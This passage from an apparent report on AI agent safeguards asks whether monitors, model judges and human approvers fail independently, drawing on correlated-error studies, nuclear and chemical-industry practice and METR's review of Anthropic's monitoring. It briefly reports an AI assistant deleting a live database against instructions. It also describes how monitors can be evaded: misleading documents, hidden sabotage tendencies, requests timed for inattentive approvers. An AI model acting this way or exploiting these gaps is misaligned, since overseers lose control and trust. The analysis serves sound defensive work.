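The value of a new safeguard depends on how many of the harmful commands missed by all the existing ones it catches. If the existing safeguards together miss a share $M$ of harmful commands, and the new one misses a share $q$ of the commands they miss, then the share missed by all of them is $M \times q$. The new safeguard's accuracy on harmful commands in general can be a poor guide to $q$.

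In Yang's test of 560 harmful agent actions, adding a pack of rules for cloud services to a rule-based filter cut the share it missed from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the added rules caught nothing that any group of three AI judges had missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of the harmful actions on its own, yet for each group of judges, it caught two or three actions that the group had missed.

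An independent safeguard can add less protection than a correlated one if it misses too much. Suppose a company's monitor misses 5% of harmful commands and the company can afford one more. If the second monitor also misses 5%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.3 with the first's, the two together would miss about 1.7% of harmful commands. If the second monitor is independent but misses 40%, the two together would miss 2%. The independent monitor would be better only if it missed less than about a third of harmful commands. Littlewood and colleagues likewise point out that two software versions built by the best method can be safer than one of them paired with a very different but much worse version.

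A new safeguard can also do harm. It may need credentials that an attacker could steal, or produce so many false alarms that staff stop reading them. People may check less carefully when they know something else is checking too. A calculation that treats the existing safeguards as unchanged leaves out all of these effects.

Hardly any companies could prove that their safeguards are independent. Even though Yang detected no correlation between the fixed rules and the AI judges, 560 harmful actions were too few to establish independence. A rule for AI agents that sets a maximum for $q$ therefore seems more practical than one that requires proof of independence. A company would collect harmful test commands that its existing safeguards miss and check how many of them the new safeguard catches. If it caught all of about 30, the company could be 95% confident that $q$ is below 10% for commands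 of that kind.

Finding those 30 takes the most work. If the existing safeguards miss 1% of harmful commands, the company would need about 3,000 test commands to find them, as many as it would need to show directly that the whole set misses fewer than one in a thousand. Most of the reduction in the number of tests therefore depends on assuming that the safeguards fail independently.

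## Do copies of one model fail together, and does using different models help?

A company that wants a second check on an agent can run another copy of the same model with different instructions or use a different model. The first option is cheaper. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) observe in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that an agent that reviews another's work is very often the same model with a different prompt. Engineers faced a similar choice with ordinary software. Unlike pumps, programs don't wear out. They fail mostly because of design mistakes, which are the same in every copy.

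### Independently written programs

In Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, 27 separately written programs did not fail independently, even though having several teams write a program separately is the obvious remedy for shared failures. Students at two American universities wrote the missile-defence programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

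Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed in a million tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed on each of two inputs. Programs from one university also failed on the same inputs as programs from the other, so a shared teacher or classroom can't explain all of the overlap.

### When nuclear regulators require a different backup

Nuclear regulators worry about identical software because digital systems now shut down reactors and start emergency cooling. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides staff reviews of such systems, lists identical copies of software among the conditions that can make redundant equipment fail together. A design mistake can go unnoticed in normal testing until an unusual event triggers it in every copy.

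The NRC deals with this problem under a separate policy from the single-failure criterion. Under the 1993 version, if a common failure could disable a safety function, the plant had to have a different means of performing either that function or another function that would serve. It also had to document why the same failure was unlikely to disable the backup. According to the text reproduced by the National Academies, control room staff could serve as the backup if they had enough time and information.

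The Commission relaxed this requirement in May 2023. The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* does not require a different backup if the applicant shows that other measures can reasonably prevent or mitigate the failure, or that the failure would not add significant risk.

Under the 2024 guidance, testing alone is adequate only for very simple devices, because the tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs. No language model could be tested this way, because it can receive a practically unlimited number of different texts. An applicant that relies on diversity must show that each part can perform the safety function by itself, and that the parts don't share resources, such as power supplies or maintenance tools, whose failure could disable the function. By this standard, the electricity operator could not count a reviewer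 from another supplier as adequate diversity if a false notice in the shared document store could mislead both the reviewer and the planning model.

How different the backup is also matters. One NRC classification separates using different technologies, such as analogue and digital equipment, from using different designs within one technology. Two language models from different suppliers are still the same technology, and they differ much less than a language model and a short list of fixed rules. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp surveyed research, standards and civil aircraft programmes in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* and found no preferred method of protection.

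The nuclear policy is too lenient for AI agent systems in one respect. The NRC staff consider shared software failures less likely than the events that a plant's basic design must withstand, so they accept analyses that use realistic assumptions instead of cautious ones. That may be reasonable for simple, carefully checked software that hardly ever fails, but shared failures have been common in tests of language models.

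### Two copies of one model on the same tasks

Bhardwaj and colleagues gave pairs of agents 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit. The first agent did its part and handed the task to the second, and each had its own requirements to meet. A program scored the results instead of an AI judge, which could have introduced errors. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small 24B, a fairly small model, and the researchers changed only the second agent's model. They registered their predictions before collecting the data.

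The last column of the table follows from their counts.

| Second agent's model | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail | Both would fail if independent | Second fails when the first has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B again | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 92% |
| Ministral 8B (also from Mistral, but smaller) | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 12B (from Google) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 87% |

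Two copies of one model both failed on 90% of the tasks that either one failed, so the second copy added very little independent evidence.

Some of this overlap could come from the handover, because a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's job harder. The researchers also ran smaller tests in which the agents received the task separately and never saw each other's work, and the failures still overlapped strongly. In one test, when either of two copies failed a task, both failed it about 83% of the time. Replacing one copy with Gemma reduced this to about 64%. Using a different model therefore helped, and it seems to have helped more when the agents worked separately.

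The effect of using a different supplier is harder to measure because Ministral 8B failed much more often than the other models. Many of its extra failures happened when the first agent had succeeded. These make the overlap look smaller without making the second agent a better check. The researchers therefore compared odds ratios, which are less sensitive to how often each agent fails. The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. It would be 1 if the failures were independent. It was about 780 for two copies of one model, 130 for the two Mistral models and 110 for the pair from different companies.

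The difference between 130 and 110 was not statistically significant. The researchers reported that their prediction failed: they had expected the link to weaken from the same model to the same company to a different company. They disclose that they chose the odds ratio after seeing the data, but the measure they had registered doesn't support the full ordering either. The test included only one other model from Mistral and one from another company, so it is weak evidence about suppliers in general. It does suggest that a buyer can conclude little just from knowing that a model comes from a different company.

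The last column matters most for a safeguard because it corresponds to the share of the existing safeguard's misses that a new one also misses. In the main test, switching from a second copy to Gemma reduced this share from 92% to 87%, a much smaller improvement than the change in the odds ratio suggests. Switching to Ministral 8B raised it to 97%, because a weak model fails most of the tasks that a stronger one fails.

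### A guarantee that does not assume independence

If an operator can't calculate the whole system's reliability by multiplying failure rates, it needs another method. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose measuring how often groups of components succeed together, then calculating the lowest system reliability those measurements allow.

With four agents, a task has 16 possible outcomes, from all four failing to all four succeeding. Let $x_c$ be the unknown probability of outcome $c$. For each measured group of agents $S$, let $\mu_S$ be the probability that everyone in the group succeeds. The guaranteed minimum for the whole system is

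$$\min_x \; x_{\text{all succeed}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c:\ \text{all of } S \text{ succeed}} x_c = \mu_S, \quad \sum_c x_c = 1, \quad x_c \geq 0.$$

Because the number of tests is limited, the method uses a confidence interval for each $\mu_S$ instead of an exact value. In 717 tasks, four copies of Mistral Small all succeeded 53% of the time. Using only the success rates of single agents and pairs, the method guaranteed a rate of at least 25%. Adding the success rates of groups of three, from the same data, raised the guarantee to 41%.

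A common alternative is to fit a standard statistical model of how failures are related, but the results can be badly wrong. In one simulation, three components had individual and pairwise success rates that matched the standard model exactly, yet all three succeeded together only 33% of the time, not the 39% the model implied. The fitted model's lower limit was correct in 36% of trials with 250 tasks but only 1% with 2,000, because more data made the estimate more precise without correcting the wrong assumption.

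An operator could adapt the method to safeguards by calculating the highest possible probability that all of them miss the same harmful command. Suppose three monitors each miss 5% of harmful commands, and any two of them both miss 1%. The probability that all three miss could then be as high as 1%, although multiplying the three miss rates would give about one in 8,000. To rule out the 1% figure, the operator would have to test all three monitors on the same commands.

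The method's guarantee covers only the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of agents in the test, so a model upgrade invalidates it. The guarantee also holds only if the program that combines the agents' results never fails. Measuring rare failures still takes thousands of tests.

### Panels of models from different families

Models from different companies also share a large part of their errors when they judge as a panel. Kohli used nine judges from seven model families, mainly to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main test, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all the judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

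Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family (about 0.44 on average) than between models from different families (0.39). The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the panel's value to 1.9 votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking the models to reason step by step also made their errors more similar.

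Many of these items were ambiguous, and people disagreed about them too, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people did not choose. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was also worth only about two votes in a separate test with definite correct answers.

The *SynthAVE* panel beat each of its members despite being worth only 2.6 votes, while Kohli found that the best judge did about as well as the panel or better. These results are compatible because a panel can remove some of its members' individual mistakes, even if it can't remove the mistakes they share, but voting helps less when one member is much better than the others. In one of Kohli's tests, for example, the best judge scored 84% and the panel 78%.

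The SynthAVE panel had 21 members, made up of seven models with three different prompts each. They checked whether product descriptions supported statements such as "the colour is silver". Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. Using different models therefore helped more than using different prompts. These scores are probably too high, because the panel's own votes helped determine which answers counted as correct. When the panel agreed with the label that the data generator had assigned, the researchers usually accepted that label without human review. A reviewer who checked 400 of those cases overturned 3%.

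### Why another family changes the result so little

Gorbett and colleagues studied cases where two models accept the same false claim, which is the error that matters most when one model checks another. They compared pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models in five families, using five sets of claims. For the main comparison, they used probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to tell whether it treats a claim as true.

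With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

This is because these readers made many mistakes, so much of their overlap was coincidence, which a lower correlation doesn't reduce. In the fairest comparison, limited to families with more than one model, coincidence accounted for about 5% of false claims, and the extra overlap due to correlation fell from 4.9% to 3.8%.

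Safeguards against catastrophe should make far fewer mistakes, so correlation would matter more. If two monitors each missed 1% of harmful commands and their misses had a correlation of 0.36, both would miss about one command in 270. At a correlation of 0.26, both would miss about one in 370. That is a more useful improvement, but if the monitors were independent, both would miss only one in 10,000.

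The share of false claims that both models accepted varied widely around the average, from 0.5% to 29% depending on the pair and the set of claims. A company would therefore learn much more from testing its own pair of models than from checking whether they belong to different families.

Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a test that doesn't require knowing the right answers. A company can ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The test can prove that two models fail together, but it can't rule this out, because both models could consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

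### Do better models share more mistakes?

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They tested 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, grouped them by accuracy, and compared each with models from other developers in the same group.

Good models agree often simply because they are usually right, so the comparison has to correct for this. A basic version of the measure is

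$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share one would expect from independent models with the same accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of questions. If they actually matched on 91%, $\kappa$ would be 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by also counting which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was.

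Harder questions explained little of the trend, and models trained to follow instructions showed it more strongly. AI judges also gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. If monitors behave the same way, they may be most lenient towards the agents whose mistakes they are least able to detect.

Elliot Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 from a study of more than 350 models. Kohli reports that on some tests, the models in that study agreed on the wrong answer 60% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that errors become more correlated as models become more capable.

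Despite this trend, better models can still fail together less often in total. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of cases, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors. Both are then wrong on 8.8% of cases. If later versions are each wrong on 5% of cases and the correlation rises to 0.5, both are wrong on only 2.6%. The system is safer, mostly because each model makes fewer mistakes, but the second model now catches 48% of the first one's mistakes, down from 56%.

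More recent results are broadly similar, but they come from different tasks, so they can't establish a trend. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, asked seven models from seven companies, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, to judge 3,241 computer programs. Newer and stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, had written many of the programs. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.28, which makes the seven worth about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was wrong on 569 programs, and on 370 of those, at least five of the seven judges gave the same wrong verdict.

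Shu then replaced one judge with the result of running a small part of each program's test suite. This left the number of independent votes essentially unchanged, but it raised the panel's accuracy from 82.4% to 84.3% when Shu chose the replaced judge at random, and to 85.6% when the judge came from the majority side. The tests alone did better, at 87.6%. Part of their advantage came from Shu defining a correct program as one that passed the full test suite, which meant that a partial run could never reject a correct program. Still, running a program provides information that another language model can't get by reading it.

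Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran a smaller test with a stronger model, Grok 4.5, as the first agent and Mistral Small as the second. Grok failed 33 of 1,901 tasks, and Mistral Small failed all 33 too. If the failures had been independent, both models would have failed on about two tasks. The handover may have caused many of these joint failures, and 33 failures is a small sample. But Grok's low failure rate did not prevent the failures from coinciding.

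### From common mistakes to rare catastrophes

Most of these experiments measured mistakes that happened in 15% to 40% of cases. A safeguard against a power cut or the destruction of customer records should fail far less often, and the same correlations may not apply to such rare failures. Some rare failures are random slips, such as an unlucky choice of words, and a second copy might well avoid them. Others happen when a particular input exposes a flaw in the model, and a second copy that reads the same input would probably fail too.

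The second kind probably becomes more important as models improve. Developers can remove many ordinary mistakes through training, which would leave failures in unusual situations that the training did not cover. Knight and Leveson's programs rarely failed but still failed together, which is some evidence that rare failures are not necessarily independent. But those were conventional programs, so the comparison with language models is loose.

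The Bhardwaj experiment also differs from monitoring because its agents had to complete their own work. A monitor only has to recognise that an action is dangerous, which may be easier. For example, spotting a command that deletes a live database could require much less skill than writing a correct database update. If so, the 90% overlap would overstate how often a second copy misses a dangerous action. But a monitor may lack the context needed to recognise that a routine-looking command is harmful.

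None of these experiments tested a model trying to deceive its operators, or an attacker who had studied the models. Even without such tests, there is reason to expect copies to fail together. If the weights contain a hidden tendency to sabotage certain work, every copy has it. An attacker who finds a document that misleads one copy has a good chance of misleading another with it. Using two different models at least forces the attacker to find something that misleads both, but none of these studies measured how hard that would be.

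The evidence is therefore strong enough to reject the starting assumption that failures are independent, both for copies of one model and for different models. But it doesn't establish a correlation that a company could use to estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

### When copies should count as one component

Whether two copies of a model count as one component should depend on the cause of the failure. Copies on separate servers are separate components if the concern is a server crash, because one can keep working when the other stops. They should count as one component for failures of judgement, because their judgement comes from the same weights.

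| Cause of failure | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|
| A server crashes | Two components, if they run on separate servers | Two components, if they run on separate servers |
| Someone tampers with the weights | One component | Two components, if their suppliers and update channels are separate |
| A harmful command looks safe, or a document misleads the model | One component | One component, until tests on that pair show otherwise |

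The analysis should not count a copy of a model as a separate component just because it has a new prompt, role or product name. SynthAVE's results suggest that different prompts add some protection, and a company may have good reason to use them, but the analysis should still assume that all the copies can fail at once. The same should probably apply to two models adapted from one base model, since they inherit much of the same training. Goel and colleagues compared models only with those from other developers, partly to keep such relationships from distorting their results.

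A reviewer that uses a different model can count as a second layer of protection, but whether it does should depend on a test of the actual pair of models. Suppose the electricity operator wants to replace its reviewer, currently a copy of the planning model, with another company's model. It could collect about 30 harmful software packages that the planning model fails to recognise and give them to the new reviewer. If the new reviewer blocks them all, the operator can count it as a second layer against packages of that kind. If it lets 12 through, it is still better than another copy, but the operator shouldn't count it as a second layer.

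The operator would need to repeat the test whenever either supplier changed its model, because two models that fail differently today may fail in the same way after an update. The operator would also have to remove shared causes of failure outside the models, such as the document store.

For the most dangerous actions, the operator should also have at least one safeguard that doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. For example, the control computers could block new software from being installed at more than one substation until engineers have watched it run at the first one for a day. That limit would hold even if every model approved the software, as long as none of the models could change the limit.

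## Can a monitor or a human approver be counted as a separate safeguard?

The electricity operator's human approver and permission check don't run on the planning model, so a flaw in the model's weights can't disable them directly. They can still fail when the model does, for example if the approver trusts a misleading summary that the model wrote.

### Conditions for a separate check

A check on an agent's actions should count as a separate safeguard only if it meets five conditions:

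- It has its own evidence of what the action will do, from a source the agent doesn't control.
- Whatever makes the agent act harmfully is unlikely to make the check fail too.
- It can stop the action before harm occurs.
- If it gives no answer, the action does not go ahead.
- Its owners regularly test it with harmful actions.

A check can have its own evidence and still share a cause of failure with the agent. For example, an approver who compares the actual settings in the update with the same false vendor notice that misled the model will probably accept them. A reviewer from another supplier differs in design from the planning model, but if it reads only the summary, it has no evidence of its own.

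Whether a check comes in time depends on the action. An engineer who reads the logs every morning can have a bad setting reversed, but can't recall confidential records that an agent sent out overnight. The morning review could therefore count as a safeguard for restoring what agents have changed, but not for preventing irreversible actions.

A safe default is inconvenient because work stops when the approver is asleep or the monitor crashes. Some companies may be tempted to let requests go through after a time limit, but that would give no protection against an agent that sends its request while the approver is asleep.

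Human approvers need testing as well as programs. An approver who hasn't seen a harmful request for a year may have stopped looking for one, and the approval log would look the same either way. The company can find out by occasionally placing a fake harmful request in the queue, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto X-ray scans of luggage. The gateway would have to discard the fake request if the approver accepted it.

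### How the process industry decides

Engineers at chemical plants and refineries have a similar problem when they decide whether an alarm counts as protection. In a layer of protection analysis, they estimate how often something will start an accident, then multiply that frequency by each independent protection layer's probability of failure. Because the multiplication assumes the layers are independent, the industry restricts what qualifies. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* gives the usual tests: a layer must be specific, auditable, independent and dependable.

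GE's *Safeguards and IPLs* applies nearly the same tests to a vessel whose liquid level could fall too low. A controller is meant to close a valve to keep pressure from reaching the equipment downstream. If the controller fails, a low-level alarm alerts an operator. The alarm counts as a separate layer because it measures the level through its own connections and hardware, staff can inspect it routinely, and it is available at least 90% of the time.

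An approver with its own evidence is like an alarm with its own connection to the vessel. The requirement to be specific is also useful for AI, since a monitor told only to flag anything suspicious would be hard to give much credit. None of the four tests explicitly requires a safe default, so agent deployments need that as a separate condition, because software often carries on after an error, as Shah and colleagues found in open-source agent projects.

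Even layers that qualify as separate safeguards get modest credit. A screening table from AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, lists an assumed failure rate of one in 100 demands for a relief valve, although published estimates ranged from one in 10 to one in 100,000. For the ordinary control system, it lists one in 10. Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* also gives one in 10 for an alarm and the operator's response together, provided the alarm shares no hardware with whatever started the problem.

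The industry also limits how much protection engineers can claim from one system. According to Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, the relevant standard caps the risk reduction they can claim from the ordinary control system at a factor of 10, and restricts how often they can count that system in a single accident scenario. Kenexis adds that a standby controller is not redundancy. Orchestration software plays a similar role in an agent deployment, because it runs the agent and often the checks too. A similar cap on the total risk reduction claimed for those checks would stop a company from claiming a factor of 10 for each of six checks that one software bug could disable.

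Engineers can also overestimate a layer's reliability by leaving out some of its parts. *Understanding IPL Boundaries* (Dowell, 2018) explains that the failure probability of a relief device has to account for any valve in the pipes leading to and from it, since a closed valve would make the device useless. For a human approver, the calculation has to cover the program that selects which commands to show, the screen, the person and the connection that carries a refusal back to the gateway. Some of these parts may also belong to other safeguards. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, notes that alarm, protection and control systems may share their human interface, logic, utilities and management.

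### Monitors that judge and rules that don't

A model-based monitor can recognise harmful actions that nobody listed in advance. For example, it can compare a software change with the request and flag a part that the engineer didn't ask for. However, an attacker can mislead it with a persuasive comment in the code, or with the same document that misled the agent. Using a monitor model from another company helps only partly, because models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes.

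A fixed rule applies no matter what the agent argues. If the permission check allows changes only on listed machines, it will block a change to any other machine. But the check catches only what its rules describe, so it will still allow a dangerous setting on a listed machine.

This advantage exists only if a program outside the model enforces the rule. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The analyst assumes that the model has failed, so a prohibition in its prompt should get no credit. A list of permitted commands should also get no credit if the agent can edit it with its own credentials.

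It is also safer to restrict what the agent is able to do than to search its commands for dangerous words. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents that damaged users' files, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. A word filter would let it through, which may partly explain why the list of forbidden patterns in Yang's tests missed most harmful actions. Credentials that don't allow deletion, or a storage system that keeps deleted files for two days, work regardless of how the script is worded.

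Such a rule also blocks useful actions. For example, an agent that can't delete anything can't free up disk space. Companies will therefore still need a model or a person to judge actions that are sometimes harmful and sometimes necessary. Fixed rules can limit the damage when that judgement is wrong, as a limit of one substation a day would for the electricity operator.

### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

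Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring that happens after the fact from measures that can block an action, such as restricted computing environments, reviews of code changes and blocking classifiers. Only measures that can block an action could meet the third condition when the action is irreversible.

According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), roughly half of the text that Anthropic's agent software processes reaches an automated monitor at some point. A further stage filters out false alarms, and specialists then read about 50 agent sessions a week.

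Dowell's point about boundaries applies here. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of the harmful sessions it sees, the filter keeps 90% of those, and the specialists recognise 90% of what they read. If harmful sessions are spread evenly, the system catches only about 36% of them, mostly because half never reach the monitor. The true figure could be much higher if Anthropic monitors its riskiest uses first. It could also be lower, because the blog reports that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, although Anthropic left them out of the public version.

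In October, METR published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

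The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it did not test the monitoring itself. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. Separately, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the monitoring earlier in the year and found several new vulnerabilities, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic has fixed some of them.

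For a single-failure analysis, the reason METR gave matters more than the rating. Limited capability reduces risk, but the next model may not have the same limits, so an operator can't count on it as a safeguard after an upgrade. The review also suggests that outsiders should be careful about crediting a monitor based on its published description, since in this case the people who saw more of the evidence had less confidence in the monitoring.

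### What repeated approval does to people

Some of the best evidence on human approvers comes from software projects that accept code written by agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub. The study compares the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

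Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so. Across ten groups of reviews ordered by experience, requests for changes fell from 11.2% in the first to 5.6% in the last, and comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

The agents may have improved, which would justify more approvals. Yu and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation. A reviewer's experience predicted approval, but the date hardly did, and the typical code change did not get smaller. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of the agents' changes rose. But the researchers had no measure of code quality, so they couldn't rule out the explanation. The drop in comments also doesn't necessarily show inattention,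 because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to write.

Even justified trust can weaken a safeguard against rare events. A reviewer who has seen 200 good changes from an agent has reason to read the next one less closely, and a compromised agent could wait for that moment. The median time from proposal to review also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which Yu and colleagues think mostly reflects longer queues. Long queues also create pressure to abandon the safe default of waiting for approval, because the wait delays work for longer.

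Some users respond by turning approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of file damage and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the agent's software had approved the action automatically, and in 31 the approval request did not explain what the command would do to the files. Some users faced hundreds of requests in a session. These numbers aren't failure rates, because people rarely report requests they read and refused.

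*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of people who use coding agents, notes that these agents require approval for different actions and that developers can approve some actions in advance through settings. An analyst therefore has to check the current settings before assuming that a person sees every deletion.

People also miss rare things when they are looking for something else. Radpour cites a 2013 experiment by Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe in which 20 of 24 radiologists searching lung scans for signs of cancer missed a picture of a gorilla in one of them. An approver checking commands for ordinary mistakes could similarly overlook an unusual, more serious one.

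There is still a good case for using people. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017), a paper on chemical plants, argues that operators can be a great safeguard because they can recognise a false alarm and prevent an unnecessary shutdown. An approver may likewise know something about a server that nobody has told the agent or the monitor. But an approver who answers hundreds of requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, has a much harder job than a plant operator who responds to an occasional alarm about one known danger.

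A company can make the approver's job more like the plant operator's by letting fixed rules handle routine commands and sending only a few serious ones to a person. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else examine long runs of approvals. The company should still test approvers under the conditions in which it will rely on them. Boeing failed to do this when it counted on pilots in its 737 MAX analysis.

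### How one person's mistake affects the next

Nuclear analysts have a method for the common case in which two checks are partly dependent. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which the NRC published as a handbook, sorts the dependence between two human actions into five levels. Let $N$ be the probability that the second checker, working alone, misses an error. THERP gives a formula for the probability that the second checker misses an error that the first has already missed.

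| Dependence | Second misses after the first has missed | If $N$ is 1% | Both miss, if the first also misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $N$ | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | $(1+19N)/20$ | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | $(1+6N)/7$ | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | $(1+N)/2$ | 50% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

On one reading of the formula for low dependence, the second checker repeats the first one's mistake in one case out of 20 and works independently in the other 19. The share of repeated mistakes is one in seven at moderate dependence and one in two at high. For two checkers with the same miss rate, this share equals the correlation $\rho$ between their misses. A correlation of 0.3, close to what several studies found between AI models, therefore falls between moderate and high dependence.

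Under these formulas, improving the second checker may help very little. If training cuts the second checker's own miss rate from 1% to 0.1%, its chance of missing what the first checker missed falls only from 6% to 5.1% at low dependence and hardly changes at high dependence. Giving the second checker separate evidence would probably help more.

The analyst must choose the level of dependence, usually by considering how closely the two tasks are related, how close they are in time and place, and whether the same people do both. The numbers in the formulas also rest largely on expert judgement. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park set out to replace them with values based on experiments.

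The method describes people who follow other people, so applying it to a person who checks an AI agent is an extrapolation, but this is still better than assuming zero dependence without saying so. An approver who reads only the agent's summary probably has high or complete dependence on the agent. One who sees the actual settings and the result of a simulation might reasonably be rated at low or moderate dependence. If two engineers approve in turn and the second can see that the first has approved, an analyst should probably assume at least moderate dependence between them.

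### Radpour's case for an imperfect second check

Radpour thinks that safety researchers often underestimate how useful imperfect AI can be. The LabSafety Bench paper, which tests whether models can recognise laboratory hazards, concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy in laboratories because none exceeded 70% accuracy at identifying hazards. Radpour replies that a hazard goes undetected only when the person and the AI both miss it. If a person notices 80% of hazards and the AI notices 70%, both miss only 6%, compared with 20% for the person alone. A tired person on a night shift might notice only 50%, and the same AI would cut the misses from 50% to 15%.

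These figures assume that the person and the AI miss hazards independently. Radpour plausibly suggests that the two might make different mistakes because a model doesn't get tired or grow used to a danger after months of routine work. But Radpour also accepts that the most dangerous situation is when people defer uncritically to a wrong answer from the AI.

The argument holds up fairly well even if the person's and the AI's misses aren't independent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, both miss about 11.5% of hazards, still far fewer than the 20% the person misses alone. Some complacency is tolerable too. With independent misses, the pair does worse than the unaided person only if relying on the AI cuts the share of hazards the person notices from 80% to less than a third. Radpour also cites a clinical study in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%.

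However, in Radpour's laboratory the person does the work and the AI comments on it. A false alarm there takes a moment's attention. In most agent deployments the AI does the work and the person watches, and people's attention fades during that kind of task. The argument is therefore a good reason to add an AI monitor alongside a human approver, but not to rely more on the approver. Ideally, the approver should decide before seeing the monitor's verdict, because a reassuring verdict could discourage careful reading.

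A pair of checks can also reduce risk without meeting the single-failure criterion. If the AI in Radpour's example stops working, the person misses 20% of hazards, and if the person stops paying attention, the AI misses 30%. Both figures are far too high for an action that could cause a catastrophe.

### How much credit each check deserves

The table gives a reasonable starting point for irreversible actions. A factor of 10 means the check stops at least nine in ten harmful actions that would otherwise go ahead.

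| Check | Credit |
|---|---|
| A limit on what the agent can do, enforced by a program it can't change | A full layer for the actions the limit covers, and none for others |
| A monitor that uses a different model, has its own evidence and can block the action | Up to a factor of 10, after tests on harmful actions that the agent's model fails to recognise |
| A monitor that is a copy of the agent's model | None for errors of judgement |
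| A review after the action | None, though it may count towards restoring reversible changes |
| An approver who sees the action's real effects and handles few requests | Up to a factor of 10, after tests with fake harmful requests |
| An approver who reads the agent's summary or a stream of routine requests | None |

The limit of 10 for a good approver matches what the process industry allows a plant operator with a separate alarm, and it is about as much as a company could establish. The 30 tests that support a factor of 10 are manageable, but a factor of 100 would take about 300 without a miss. At one fake request per working day, 300 tests of a single approver would take more than a year. A monitor can complete them in an afternoon, so a company could credit it with more than a factor of 10 against accidental errors. The limit of 10 still seems wise against an attacker who can look for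 wording that the monitor misses.

On this basis, none of the electricity operator's reviewer, permission check and approver would count as a separate safeguard against a bad setting on an approved machine. The easiest improvement is probably to have a separate program that neither model can influence compare the old and new settings and show the approver the difference.

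## Can harm occur when no single component has failed?

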